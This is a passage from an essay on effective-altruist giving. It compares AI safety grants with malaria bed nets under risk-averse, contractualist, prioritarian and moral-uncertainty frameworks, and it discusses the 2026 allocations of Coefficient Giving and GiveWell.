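The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but under the risk-averse rule the miserable one gets almost five times the weight. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures more likely in proportion, it is worth about a billion happy years to a risk-neutral donor. Under the risk-averse rule, the extra chance of misery counts about three times as much as the extra chance of happiness, so the donation does harm equivalent to losing about 9 million happy years, and raising the chance of extinction would be an improvement.

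Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must choose between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent. Five would take the risk and three wouldn't. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm others, the preferences of the more cautious among them should count for more. Most people are risk-averse, so a donor choosing on humanity's behalf should perhaps be risk-averse too.

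He doesn't want anyone to act on the conclusion. He says many readers will instead reject total utilitarianism or consequentialism, and he remains agnostic. A donor who accepts a side-constraint against killing can rule out hastening extinction from the start, but she still has to decide whether to pay to prevent extinction.

Pettigrew considers whether art, science and other achievements might add value to the happy future beyond its pleasures. With R(p) = p^1.5, they would need to multiply its value by about 2.5 to reverse the result. With slightly more risk aversion, p^1.6, even multiplying it by 8 wouldn't be enough. In reply to the objection that his rule can override what everybody affected prefers, he says that so can any plausible theory that judges outcomes by total wellbeing when people have different attitudes to risk.

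His probabilities are more open to dispute. Pettigrew finds that changing the risk of extinction doesn't affect the result, but the chances of the two extreme futures matter a lot. If both were 100 times as likely, at 1 in 1,000 for happiness and 1 in 100,000 for misery, the same risk-averse donor would want to prevent extinction. The rule p^1.5 shrinks a chance of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of about 300, but a chance of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only about 30. Someone who expects safe AI to make a long happy future reasonably likely can therefore be moderately risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

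The result can also change if the donation makes the survivors' future better. Pettigrew finds that a moderately risk-averse donor needs only a fairly small improvement to prefer such a donation to hastening extinction, while a more risk-averse donor needs a much larger one. This matters for AI because some of the work is meant to stop a dictator or a hostile system from controlling the future. With Pettigrew's numbers, moving a 1 in a trillion chance from the miserable future to the mediocre one is worth about 15 million happy years, while saving 100 children is worth about 7,000. So risk aversion may count against work that only prevents extinction, but it strongly favours preventing the worst futures and doesn't by itself put poverty first.

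### Effects nobody can foresee

All these calculations assume that a donor can tell whether her grant will make the future better or worse. But safety work may hasten dangerous AI, as we saw, and a law meant to slow one company may help a more reckless one. Philosophers call someone clueless when she can't tell whether an act's good effects outweigh its bad ones.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that distant effects are harder to predict than near ones, but reply in their 2019 draft that the far future is so long that even a small influence on it matters. If there is a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years, its expected length is 10 million years, or 100,000 times the next century. To match the best short-term act, an act therefore needs to do only 1/100,000 as much good per century in the far future as the short-term act does in this one.

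That answers someone who thinks the effects are small, but it doesn't help if nobody knows whether they are good or bad. Suppose the AI grant has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it achieves 2% of what we assumed. With 10^14 future people, it still saves 2,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the malaria grant. If the chances are reversed, the expected result is a loss of 2,000 lives. Whether the grant does more good than harm depends on a difference of two percentage points, which no evidence we have can establish.

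Preventing extinction requires less prediction than other attempts to help the distant future. Because extinction is permanent, a donor only has to judge whether her grant makes humanity more likely to survive the next few decades, rather than predict a chain of events lasting thousands of years. That judgment is still hard, but people can at least study how AI systems behave and what companies and governments do with the research.

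A total utilitarian who chooses bed nets still faces the problem. Trials measure how many children the nets save, but not what those children and their descendants will do. If later risk is 0.01% a century, even the undetectable increase of 1 in 500 billion from the last section would cancel out all 200 lives.

If later risk stays at 20%, though, the accidental increase needed to cancel them is 2,000 times larger, at 1 in 250 million. High risk makes it less likely that anyone will be around to experience the distant effects, so the effects we can measure count for more. For a donor who counts only people now alive, the malaria grant would have to raise the risk by 1 in 40 million before it did more harm than good, and it is hard to see how $1 million of nets could do that. Her estimate for AI is less secure, because nobody can yet measure whether a safety grant helps or harms people now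 alive.

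## Check the ranking against views that do not add up benefits

Every calculation so far has added up benefits to different people. We estimated that the illustrative AI grant prevents 8 expected deaths by multiplying a tiny benefit to each person by 8 billion. Some philosophers reject this multiplication, and people who agree with them can still be effective altruists under the movement's definition.

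### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version of this refusal in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if, and because, we can't justify it to other people. We can't justify an act if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. People may object only on their own behalf, by pointing to what the principle would do to them, so five people with small objections can't combine them into a large one.

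Scanlon imagines Jones, a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks from equipment that is broadcasting the World Cup final. Freeing him means cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. If we add up the annoyance of enough viewers, it outweighs his pain. Scanlon compares Jones with each viewer separately, finds that no viewer would suffer nearly as much as he does, and concludes that we must free him. Philosophers often say that each person has a claim to our help, which is stronger the more she stands to gain from it.

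The number of people can still matter when their claims are equally strong. If we can save either one person or two others, Scanlon thinks simply saving the one would treat the second of the two as if he weren't there.

### Fischer's argument for malaria prevention

In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this theory to donations. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation.

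Some views that do not add up benefits hold, as in Jones's case, that a few grave harms outweigh any number of tiny ones. They extend this to risk by discounting each person's claim by the probability of the harm. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Adding up benefits favours helping the 200, which prevents 2 expected deaths instead of 0.5. Fischer favours helping Amy, because her claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's.

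The last step is to compare the two causes. A malaria donation lowers some children's risk of death by far more than a donation to prevent extinction lowers anyone's. Because the harm is death in both cases, those children have the strongest claims, and the donor should help them.

The 10^14 future people who dominated the total utilitarian's calculation hardly matter under contractualism. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even if we knew who someone's parents would be, that particular person would be extremely unlikely to exist. Fischer therefore gives each possible person an almost negligible claim. He rejects the reply that we owe a justification to future people, whoever they turn out to be. Contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, he argues, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to strangers in the far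 future.

It seems wrong to bury poison that will kill whoever lives in a valley in 200 years, but that answer would permit it, because each possible victim was very unlikely to be born. Curran avoids this problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* but reaches a similar conclusion about donations. She assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as we do, and argues that we can't influence the distant future reliably enough to improve any one person's prospects by much.

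Fischer accepts that AI could be an exception. If the danger is high, threatens people now alive, and can be reduced enough by a donor, AI safety comes first even under contractualism. He doubts that most people's estimates are that high. The 10% median estimate among AI researchers makes it easier to show that the danger is high, but not that a donor can reduce it enough.

An AI might also do something worse than kill people. Fischer thinks lowering one person's risk of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% could matter more than lowering another's risk of death from 20% to 10%. But he expects the chance of such a fate to be far smaller than in this example, and he finds it hard to imagine justifying the choice to a child with malaria.

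He also doesn't claim that contractualism supports everything effective altruists do about poverty. It most clearly supports programmes like GiveWell's top charities, which are very likely to help someone a great deal. A campaign to reform a poor country's trade policy might have a higher expected value but a small chance of success, so each person would have only a weak claim to it.

### Whether the size of the donation changes the verdict

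The comparison depends on how much money we consider at once. On Lifland's original estimate, $3 billion of AI safety work lowers everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. GiveWell's average for bed nets is $5,500 per life saved. Suppose, for round numbers, that supplying a net costs $5.50 and that each net protects one child. Then 1,000 nets save one life, so each lowers a child's risk of death by 1 in 1,000.

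| Donation | Cut in each living person's risk from AI | Children who get nets | Cut in each child's risk from malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 600 million | 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 3 million | 180,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $3 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 545 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Each person's claim to AI safety work grows with the size of the donation, because more money does more for the same 8 billion people. A larger malaria donation instead reaches more children. If the donor has $5,000, a child's claim to a net is about 600,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to AI safety work, but if she has $3 billion, the claims are equally strong. In that case, a contractualist who lets numbers decide between equal claims should fund the AI work, because more people have a claim to it.

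That tie depends on Lifland's uncorrected estimate. Fischer mentions a 1 in 10,000 cut in risk as a common assumption, which would make the child's claim ten times as strong. If we correct Lifland's figure for diminishing returns and for work that fails or does harm, the $3 billion lowers each person's risk by 1 in 50,000. The child's claim is then 50 times as strong, the same ratio as in Amy's case. So even at the largest scale, a contractualist needs an optimistic view of AI safety work to put it first.

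It isn't obvious which row a donor should use. Judging each gift separately makes the verdict depend on how the money is divided among donors, as does the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities.

Fischer judges claims by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, which philosophers call the ex ante view. Scanlon himself holds the ex post view, which considers the harms someone will end up suffering, whoever that is. Curran illustrates the difference with a disease that will kill exactly one of a million people unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Each would rather run a 1 in a million risk of death than feel sick, so on the ex ante view everyone has a claim against the pill. On the ex post view, they should all take it, because a death outweighs any one person's nausea.

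On the ex post view, malaria prevention ranks above AI work at every scale. Spending $5,000 on nets has about a 60% chance of saving at least one child. Spending $3 billion on nets would almost certainly save hundreds of thousands, while the $3 billion AI programme would almost certainly save nobody.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, makes this argument with a philanthropist who can save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a 1 in a million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It prevents 50 expected deaths, but it will almost certainly save no one, and there is no realistic outcome in which it saves 50 people. He therefore can't tell the patients that he is letting them die to save more people. She concludes that both the ex ante and ex post views imply he should treat the patients.

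### What it costs to refuse to add

Governments often face similar choices. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. Engineers could remove the danger, but the money would otherwise save one dying man, Donald, elsewhere. The work would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, but contractualism seems to require saving Donald. Curran admits that this conclusion is hard to accept.

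Her solution is to judge a programme of disaster prevention as a whole. A government that protects enough places against enough disasters will almost certainly save somebody, even though each project probably won't. She doubts that this can justify work on catastrophic risks such as AI, because each project changes the probability so little that a programme would need an impractical number of them. Her solution would also justify a useless project that belongs to a useful programme, while a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone would be hard to justify.

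The standard objection to refusing to add up benefits doesn't involve risk. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines that we can either prevent a million people from each breaking their left leg or prevent one person from breaking both legs. Someone who only compares people one at a time must help the one person, because nobody else would suffer as much, but hardly anyone believes that is right.

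Many philosophers therefore prefer partial aggregation, which adds up lesser harms only if they are serious enough compared with the worst harm at stake. On this view, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. This deals with the case of the broken legs, but it leaves open whether a tiny risk of death should count like a lost limb or like a headache.

Curran thinks a tiny risk of death should count like a headache. If Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road, he should go and help, despite a tiny risk of being hit by a car. He can't reasonably put his tiny risk of death ahead of the child's large one. Curran therefore thinks tiny risks shouldn't add up to outweigh large ones, just as headaches shouldn't add up to outweigh a death.

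Francis replies with a lottery that will kill 800 out of 8 million New Yorkers. We can either stop it or save Ted, a Californian, from certain death. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so if tiny risks don't count against a certain death, we have to save Ted and let 800 people die. To avoid this, Francis counts the small risks. He also thinks the strength of one person's claim can't depend on whether the others would die along with her. He would therefore remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers die, even if it meant letting 100 Texans die.

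This is the stronger argument, because it is very hard to defend letting 800 people die to save one. Harry's case shows only that he shouldn't put his own small risk first, not what to do when millions of people share such a risk. But Francis's view also has an odd result, which is that we should prevent migraines for everyone in a large enough state before preventing the death of one randomly chosen Californian. He answers that we already accept something similar. By his rough estimate, pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may kill 100 to 330 people a year, and few people think we must therefore stop making them.

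Ted's case is awkward for Fischer too, because bed nets resemble the lottery. If $1 million could pay for an operation that one dying patient needs, her claim would be about 1,000 times as strong as any single child's claim to a net. Fischer's reasoning seems to imply that we should fund the operation, although the nets would save about 180 children. A contractualist could reply that people have weaker claims to very expensive help, but the main reason to object to the expense is that the money could save so many others.

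A donor who agrees with Francis and counts only people now alive would return to the present-lives estimate, in which the two causes tie at 1 in 40 million.

### Priority to the worst off

A donor can favour the poor and still add up benefits. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a donor who accepts it weights each benefit accordingly before adding them up.

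Giving extra weight to the lives of the poor strengthens the case for malaria prevention, but by less than the full weight, because extinction would kill the poor too. Suppose the poorest tenth of humanity, 800 million people, includes all the malaria victims, and the donor gives their lives five times the weight of anyone else's. The 200 deaths that $1 million prevents then count as 1,000, and extinction counts as 800 million × 5 plus 7.2 billion, or 11.2 billion. An AI grant of the same size does as much good if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 11 million, compared with 1 in 40 million when all lives count equally.

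Raising the weight further can't move the tie past 1 in 4 million, where it would be if only the poorest tenth counted. AI safety would still be slightly ahead on Lifland's original estimate of 1 in 3 million. On his corrected estimate of 1 in 150 million, malaria prevention is ahead even without any priority for the poor.

Someone might instead say that the worst off are those who die youngest, since they have had the least life. The limit is about the same, because children under five make up a little under a tenth of humanity and extinction would kill them too.

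Giving priority to the worse off can also change how much future people's gains count. If future people will be much richer and happier than we are, their gains count for less. But Curran notes that if we expect them to be badly off, we may have to give their gains extra weight.

### What people are owed

Some people think we owe the poor redress as well as help. If colonial rule or unfair trade made a country poor, its people may have a claim against those who profited.

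Fischer asks whether such claims must come first. He imagines that Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from an agonising death. Bill owes Ann a repair, but he should save Carl. Fischer also considers lobbying for reparations for American slavery, an enormous injustice. He still doubts that any living person's claim to reparations is stronger than the claim of a child who would otherwise die of malaria.

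An AI catastrophe would kill the people owed redress before they received it, which is one more reason to prevent a catastrophe. But an AI safety grant doesn't provide any of that redress. Poor people may also have a newer complaint, against AI companies that expose them to danger without asking them or sharing the profits. That complaint is a good reason to make the companies pay for safety or stop, but a weaker reason for a donor to fund safety with money that would otherwise buy bed nets.

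In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that longtermism goes wrong before anyone compares claims. She thinks it inherits its errors from effective altruism, which took them from utilitarianism. Both try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view, as if one scale could cover everyone at every place and date. She thinks nobody can recognise systematic injustice that way, because they would need to know the history of a group's oppression and how institutions sustain it. She therefore argues that effective altruists relieve suffering without addressing its causes, including the economic system that made their donors rich. She also thinks the question of whether more happy people make the world better is empty, so she considers the huge numbers in the case for preventing extinction meaningless.

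Her main example is climate change, which Ord and MacAskill treat as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to cause extinction, although it is already killing people, many of them from groups with a long history of mistreatment. In the worked example, with 10^14 future people, a disaster that kills a billion people and then allows a full recovery counts for only about 1/100,000 as much as extinction. For a donor who counts only the living, it counts for an eighth as much. Crary is right that longtermist arithmetic can make terrible disasters look minor. But most of that effect comes from counting future people, and a donor can add up benefits without counting them.

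Defenders of effective altruism have given different replies. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer argue that effective altruists can, in principle, evaluate social movements or use methods from sociology and political theory. Singer also plays down extinction. He says that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-term future, and does good even if we aren't living at a decisive moment in history. MacAskill has written that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business.

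Crary says that Sebo and Singer keep the detached method that causes the problem, and that MacAskill's remark is empty because he goes on to recommend donating to effective charities. But she rejects Sebo and Singer's view too quickly. A researcher can study how land laws keep a community poor and estimate what a campaign to change them would achieve. The estimate would be rough, but so are the estimates for AI safety. Effective altruists who fund AI safety on that basis can't dismiss political campaigns just because nobody has tested them in a trial.

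A donor who agreed with Crary would look for movements trying to change unjust institutions. She wouldn't simply move her $1 million from AI safety to bed nets, since nets also leave those institutions in place.

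## Divide resources when disagreement remains

Someone can follow all of these arguments and still be unsure which moral view is right, and a foundation's staff can disagree even when each of them is sure. Philosophers and funders have proposed several rules for dividing money in these cases. Given the same beliefs and evidence, one rule allocates all of the money to AI safety and another allocates none.

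Suppose a donor has $10 million and thinks total utilitarianism is 40% likely to be right and a person-affecting view 60% likely. As in the earlier example, each $1 million spent on malaria prevents 200 deaths. Each $1 million spent on AI safety prevents 8 expected deaths among people now alive and preserves 100,000 expected lives out of a future population of 10^14. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the last million does as much good as the first and that saving children does not affect later populations.

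### Follow the most credible view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely. For this donor that is the person-affecting view, so she gives the whole $10 million to malaria prevention, which saves 2,000 lives. The rule doesn't require her to compare what matters on one theory with what matters on another.

But under this rule, her 40% credence has no influence until an argument raises it past 50%, and then it controls the whole budget. The result also depends on how she counts theories. Person-affecting views come in narrow and wide versions. If she lists them separately at 30% each, total utilitarianism becomes the most likely single view and AI safety gets everything, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

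### Maximise across theories

A second rule treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill proposed it in 2014 as "maximising expected choiceworthiness". An act's choiceworthiness is how good an option it is according to a given moral theory. For each act, the donor multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by the probability she assigns to that theory, then adds up the results. She picks the act with the highest total.

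Malaria prevention scores 200 per $1 million on both theories, so its expected score is 200. AI safety's expected score is 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.6 × 8, or about 40,000. That is about 200 times as high, so AI safety gets the whole budget, even though she thinks the theory that ranks it higher is probably wrong.

Her exact credences hardly affect which cause comes out ahead here. On the person-affecting view, malaria prevention is better by 192 lives per $1 million, while on total utilitarianism AI safety is better by almost 100,000. Her credence in total utilitarianism would have to fall to about 0.2% for the two causes to tie. With 10^18 future people, it would have to fall to about 1 in 5 million.

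*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the rule for this reason and proposes alternatives that treat theories more like citizens whose interests a society has to combine. A donor who uses the rule has to worry about every unlikely theory that assigns very high stakes, including theories that count against AI safety. Suppose the donor also gives 1% credence to a suffering-focused view on which preventing extinction does 10,000 times as much harm as total utilitarians think it does good. Each $1 million of AI safety work then has an expected harm equivalent to 10 million lives, far more than the 40,000, so the donor gives everything to malaria.

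The calculation also assumes that preventing a death has the same value on both theories. If it were about 350 times as valuable on the person-affecting view, the two causes would tie. Some philosophers would rescale the theories so that each has the same amount at stake. If the better cause on each theory scores 1 and the other scores 0, AI safety scores 0.4 overall and malaria prevention scores 0.6, so the whole $10 million moves to malaria prevention.

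Equal units are a reasonable assumption for these two views, since both value the lives of existing people for much the same reasons and differ mainly about who else counts. A common unit for total utilitarianism and a view like Scanlon's is much harder to find.

### Let the theories bargain

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person who is unsure about morality could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. This donor's parliament would have 40 delegates for total utilitarianism and 60 for the person-affecting view. If the delegates only voted, the 60 would spend all the money on fighting malaria, just as the donor would if she followed the view she finds most likely. The parliament improves on that approach only if the delegates have to negotiate.

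In one standard model of negotiation, the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, with each gain raised to the power of that side's share of the seats. Let *x* be the share of the budget that goes to AI safety. Each side measures its gain from the outcome it likes least, so the total utilitarians' gain is proportional to *x* and the other side's to 1 − *x*. The product *x*^0.4 × (1 − *x*)^0.6 is largest when *x* is 0.4, which gives AI safety $4 million and malaria $6 million. If the future population were 10,000 times larger, the total utilitarians' gain would grow by the same factor at every value of *x*, so the best division would not change.

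Delegates can do better when they have more than one thing to trade. Suppose a second kind of AI project also guards against attacks that would kill many people without ending humanity. Per $1 million, it preserves 95,000 future lives instead of 100,000, but it prevents 100 expected deaths among people now alive instead of 8. The total utilitarians wouldn't choose it on their own, but if the other side offers them an extra $300,000 to switch, both sides are better off. AI safety gets $4.3 million and preserves 408,500 future lives, up from 400,000. Expected deaths prevented among people now alive rise from 1,232 to 1,570, even with $300,000 less for malaria.

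The model's weak point is its assumption that failed talks would leave each side with its worst outcome. If failure instead leads to a majority vote, the 60 delegates can get everything they want by refusing to negotiate.

Rethink Priorities has a Moral Parliament Tool in which users choose how many delegates each worldview gets and compare how different rules would allocate a budget. It also has a cross-cause model that estimates the cost-effectiveness of work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk under the user's own assumptions. These tools make it easy to see which input changes an answer, but the user still has to choose the rule, and in this example that choice alone can change AI safety's share from nothing to the full $10 million.

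### Give each worldview its own budget

The donor can also skip the negotiation and divide her budget among the views in proportion to her credence in each, then spend each share on whatever is best by that view's standards.

| Rule | AI safety | Malaria prevention | Expected deaths prevented among people now alive | Expected lives preserved, including future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible view, or a majority vote | $0 | $10 million | 2,000 | 2,000 |
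| Maximise across theories | $10 million | $0 | 80 | 1 million |
| Proportional budgets, or simple bargaining | $4 million | $6 million | 1,232 | 401,000 |

Proportional budgets follow the donor's credence in each view, so a view doesn't get more money just because its stakes are larger. AI safety still gets $4 million if she raises her estimate of the number of future people from 10^14 to 10^24, but it loses $1 million if her credence in total utilitarianism falls from 40% to 30%.

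Each budget is assigned to a moral view rather than a cause, so all of the money can still go to one cause, depending on the facts. If $1 million of AI safety work lowered the risk by more than 1 in 40 million, the person-affecting budget would also go to AI safety. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, the total utilitarian budget would go to malaria.

The drawback is that ignoring the stakes can mean giving up a great deal. Compared with putting everything into AI safety, the divided budget prevents about 1,150 more deaths among people now alive but loses about 600,000 expected future lives. Someone who thinks the two numbers can be compared directly will find that hard to accept.

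Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gives the main defence of dividing resources. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, beyond a certain scale, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and spending a tenth of the budget on the best one does 5 units of good, while spending it on any other does 1. Spending the whole budget on the best one would then do 10 units of good, while splitting it equally among all ten would do 5 + 9 = 14.

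That works only when the worldviews are fairly close. In Karnofsky's example, concentrating resources on the best worldview is better once it is more than nine times as good as the others, and he accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Our donor's gap is 200 to 1. If returns to both causes diminished from the first dollar as steeply as in his example, maximising across theories would give malaria only about $5,000 of her $10 million.

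His other main argument doesn't require a common unit. Before knowing which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with far more money than the others will put some of it into everyone's causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. With returns like his, the rich person's own cause loses at most half of what it would have gained, and the others gain a lot. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings.

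This argument is stronger for a billionaire than for our donor. If returns barely diminish over $10 million, the total utilitarian side achieves 60% less under the agreement than it could have. And nobody made the agreement, so a donor who is confident in one view may wonder why it should bind her.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews, centred respectively on measurable gains in people's wellbeing (often among the very poor), preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. *Worldview Diversification* explains that Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that any common scale could compare them. Coefficient Giving concedes that it will therefore fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It also admits that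 the usual financial reason for diversifying doesn't apply, since a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause doesn't go bankrupt.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published a formula for the division, so outsiders can see only some of the results. On 23 July 2026, it raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. That is nearly as much as it had given to those recommendations over the previous decade. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state".

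AI spending has also risen steeply. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports totals of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

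In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year would probably be enough to fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk. Coefficient Giving now plans to spend far more and says it is finding many grants it wants to make. Either he underestimated how much money the field could use, or the field has grown since then. Either way, it is risky to assume that a cause already has all the money it can use.

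The two sums for 2026 are both about $1 billion, but Coefficient Giving doesn't necessarily give half its money to each cause. It also funds global health work outside GiveWell's recommendations, and the AI figure excludes its biosecurity grants, which total over $150 million so far in 2026. A commenter in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, noted that Coefficient Giving now publishes selected grants instead of a full annual list.

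Within global health, Coefficient Giving does use a common scale. It chose the $1 billion partly so that its own last dollar would do about as much good as GiveWell's. It has halved the minimum good it expects from each global health dollar, so it will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life. GiveWell had already lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6. If one threshold were higher than the other, Coefficient Giving could do more good by moving money between its own grants and GiveWell's. It doesn't compare malaria with AI this way, because that would require a common scale for both, which it rejects.

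### What other institutions' choices mean

According to GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, it expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. It also aims to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria from 2027 to 2032. Because GiveWell works only on global health and development, these plans don't show that it has compared malaria with AI safety and put malaria first.

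GiveWell's employees don't all follow its recommendations when they donate their own money. GiveWell reported in its December 2025 newsletter that some give only to its funds, while others support animal welfare, climate work or local needs.

80,000 Hours compares causes, mostly for people choosing careers. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, in 2016 it rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries under its baseline assumptions, which readers could change in a quiz. An April 2026 copy of its website lists seven core problems in this order: loss of control of AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change.

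80,000 Hours judges problems by roughly the same three criteria as Coefficient Giving. A reply in the EA Forum thread *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* adds that it also adjusts the order using surveys of its staff and outside advisers. Much of the ranking depends on counting future people. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates this by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but more than 12,000 times worse if 10^14 future people count too.

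A donor with 60% credence in a person-affecting view should therefore not adopt this order as it stands. Global health's sixth place also does not mean it is a poor choice. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) said that even the problems near the bottom of the list were hugely more pressing than most problems people work on, and gave global health as an example.

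### Whether a smaller donor should copy the split

Karnofsky didn't recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. Coefficient Giving still says that smaller donors may do better to focus on one area. A small gift won't exhaust the good opportunities in either cause, so diminishing returns are no reason to divide it. Large funders also diversify so that they can keep expert staff in several fields and change direction if their views change, but few individual donors employ staff.

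Our donor, with $10 million, may still want the overall division to reflect her 40% and 60%, but then she has to decide which money to count. If she counts only Coefficient Giving's roughly $1 billion for each cause in 2026, AI safety already has more than 40% of the total, and all of her money should go to malaria. If she also counts government aid, which 80,000 Hours puts at just under $200 billion a year worldwide, poverty has far more than 60%, and all of her money should go to AI safety. Counting what AI companies spend on safety would narrow that gap, but nobody knows by how much.

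She has no obvious way to decide which money to count, and that choice can matter more than her exact credences. I think she would do better to ask what her own money would add to each cause, and to give to both only if she can't bring herself to ignore either view.

### Common mistakes

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $276 million grant, made jointly with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that the work will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The $4,100 figure is an average for the grant, and a new donor's money may go to something less effective.

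Saving the equivalent of one life through a programme at GiveWell's new threshold costs about $13,000, up from about $10,000 at the old one. In the corrected estimate given earlier, malaria prevention was nine times cheaper than AI safety, but that estimate compared the marginal cost of AI safety with the average cost of malaria prevention. At the $13,000 threshold cost, malaria prevention is only a little over three times cheaper.

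People can make the same mistake in favour of AI safety by crediting a new donation with the results of the field's best early work. The mistake is easy to spot when someone divides a programme's total achievements by its total spending without mentioning what the next grant would pay for. A new AI donation might still fund good projects, because Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth and expects to keep turning down good proposals.

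Someone may cite present deaths while ranking causes by future ones, for example by saying that AI could kill 8 billion people and that donors should therefore put it ahead of malaria. With the illustrative grant, counting only those 8 billion people puts malaria ahead by 25 to 1, and AI safety leads by 500 to 1 only when future people are included. A listener can check which count the speaker relies on by asking what would happen to the ranking if the grant were ten times less effective. AI safety would still lead by 50 to 1 for someone who counts 10^14 future people, but would lose almost all of its advantage over malaria for someone who counts only the living and accepts Lifland's original estimate. A speaker whose ranking doesn't change is probably counting future people, and should say so.

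How a funder divides its money can be weak evidence of shared values. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for its $1 billion for GiveWell are mostly about timing, not greater concern for the poor. It expects much more money for global health to arrive later, from Good Ventures and other donors, and wants to fund the cheapest opportunities and help charities grow before then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) warns that the expected money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive. Giving through GiveWell is also an easy way to spend a large sum without hiring many people.

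The prospect of advanced AI is also a reason to spend a fixed global health budget sooner. Coefficient Giving expects that if advanced AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor people would need less charity later. This belief helped to send money to poor countries, though many people would associate it with funding AI safety.

Even the people who made the decision had different reasons for it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thinks GiveWell's grants are safer and backed by better evidence, which makes them a modestly useful form of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads its global health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of funding thresholds already accounts for that benefit. They also disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive.
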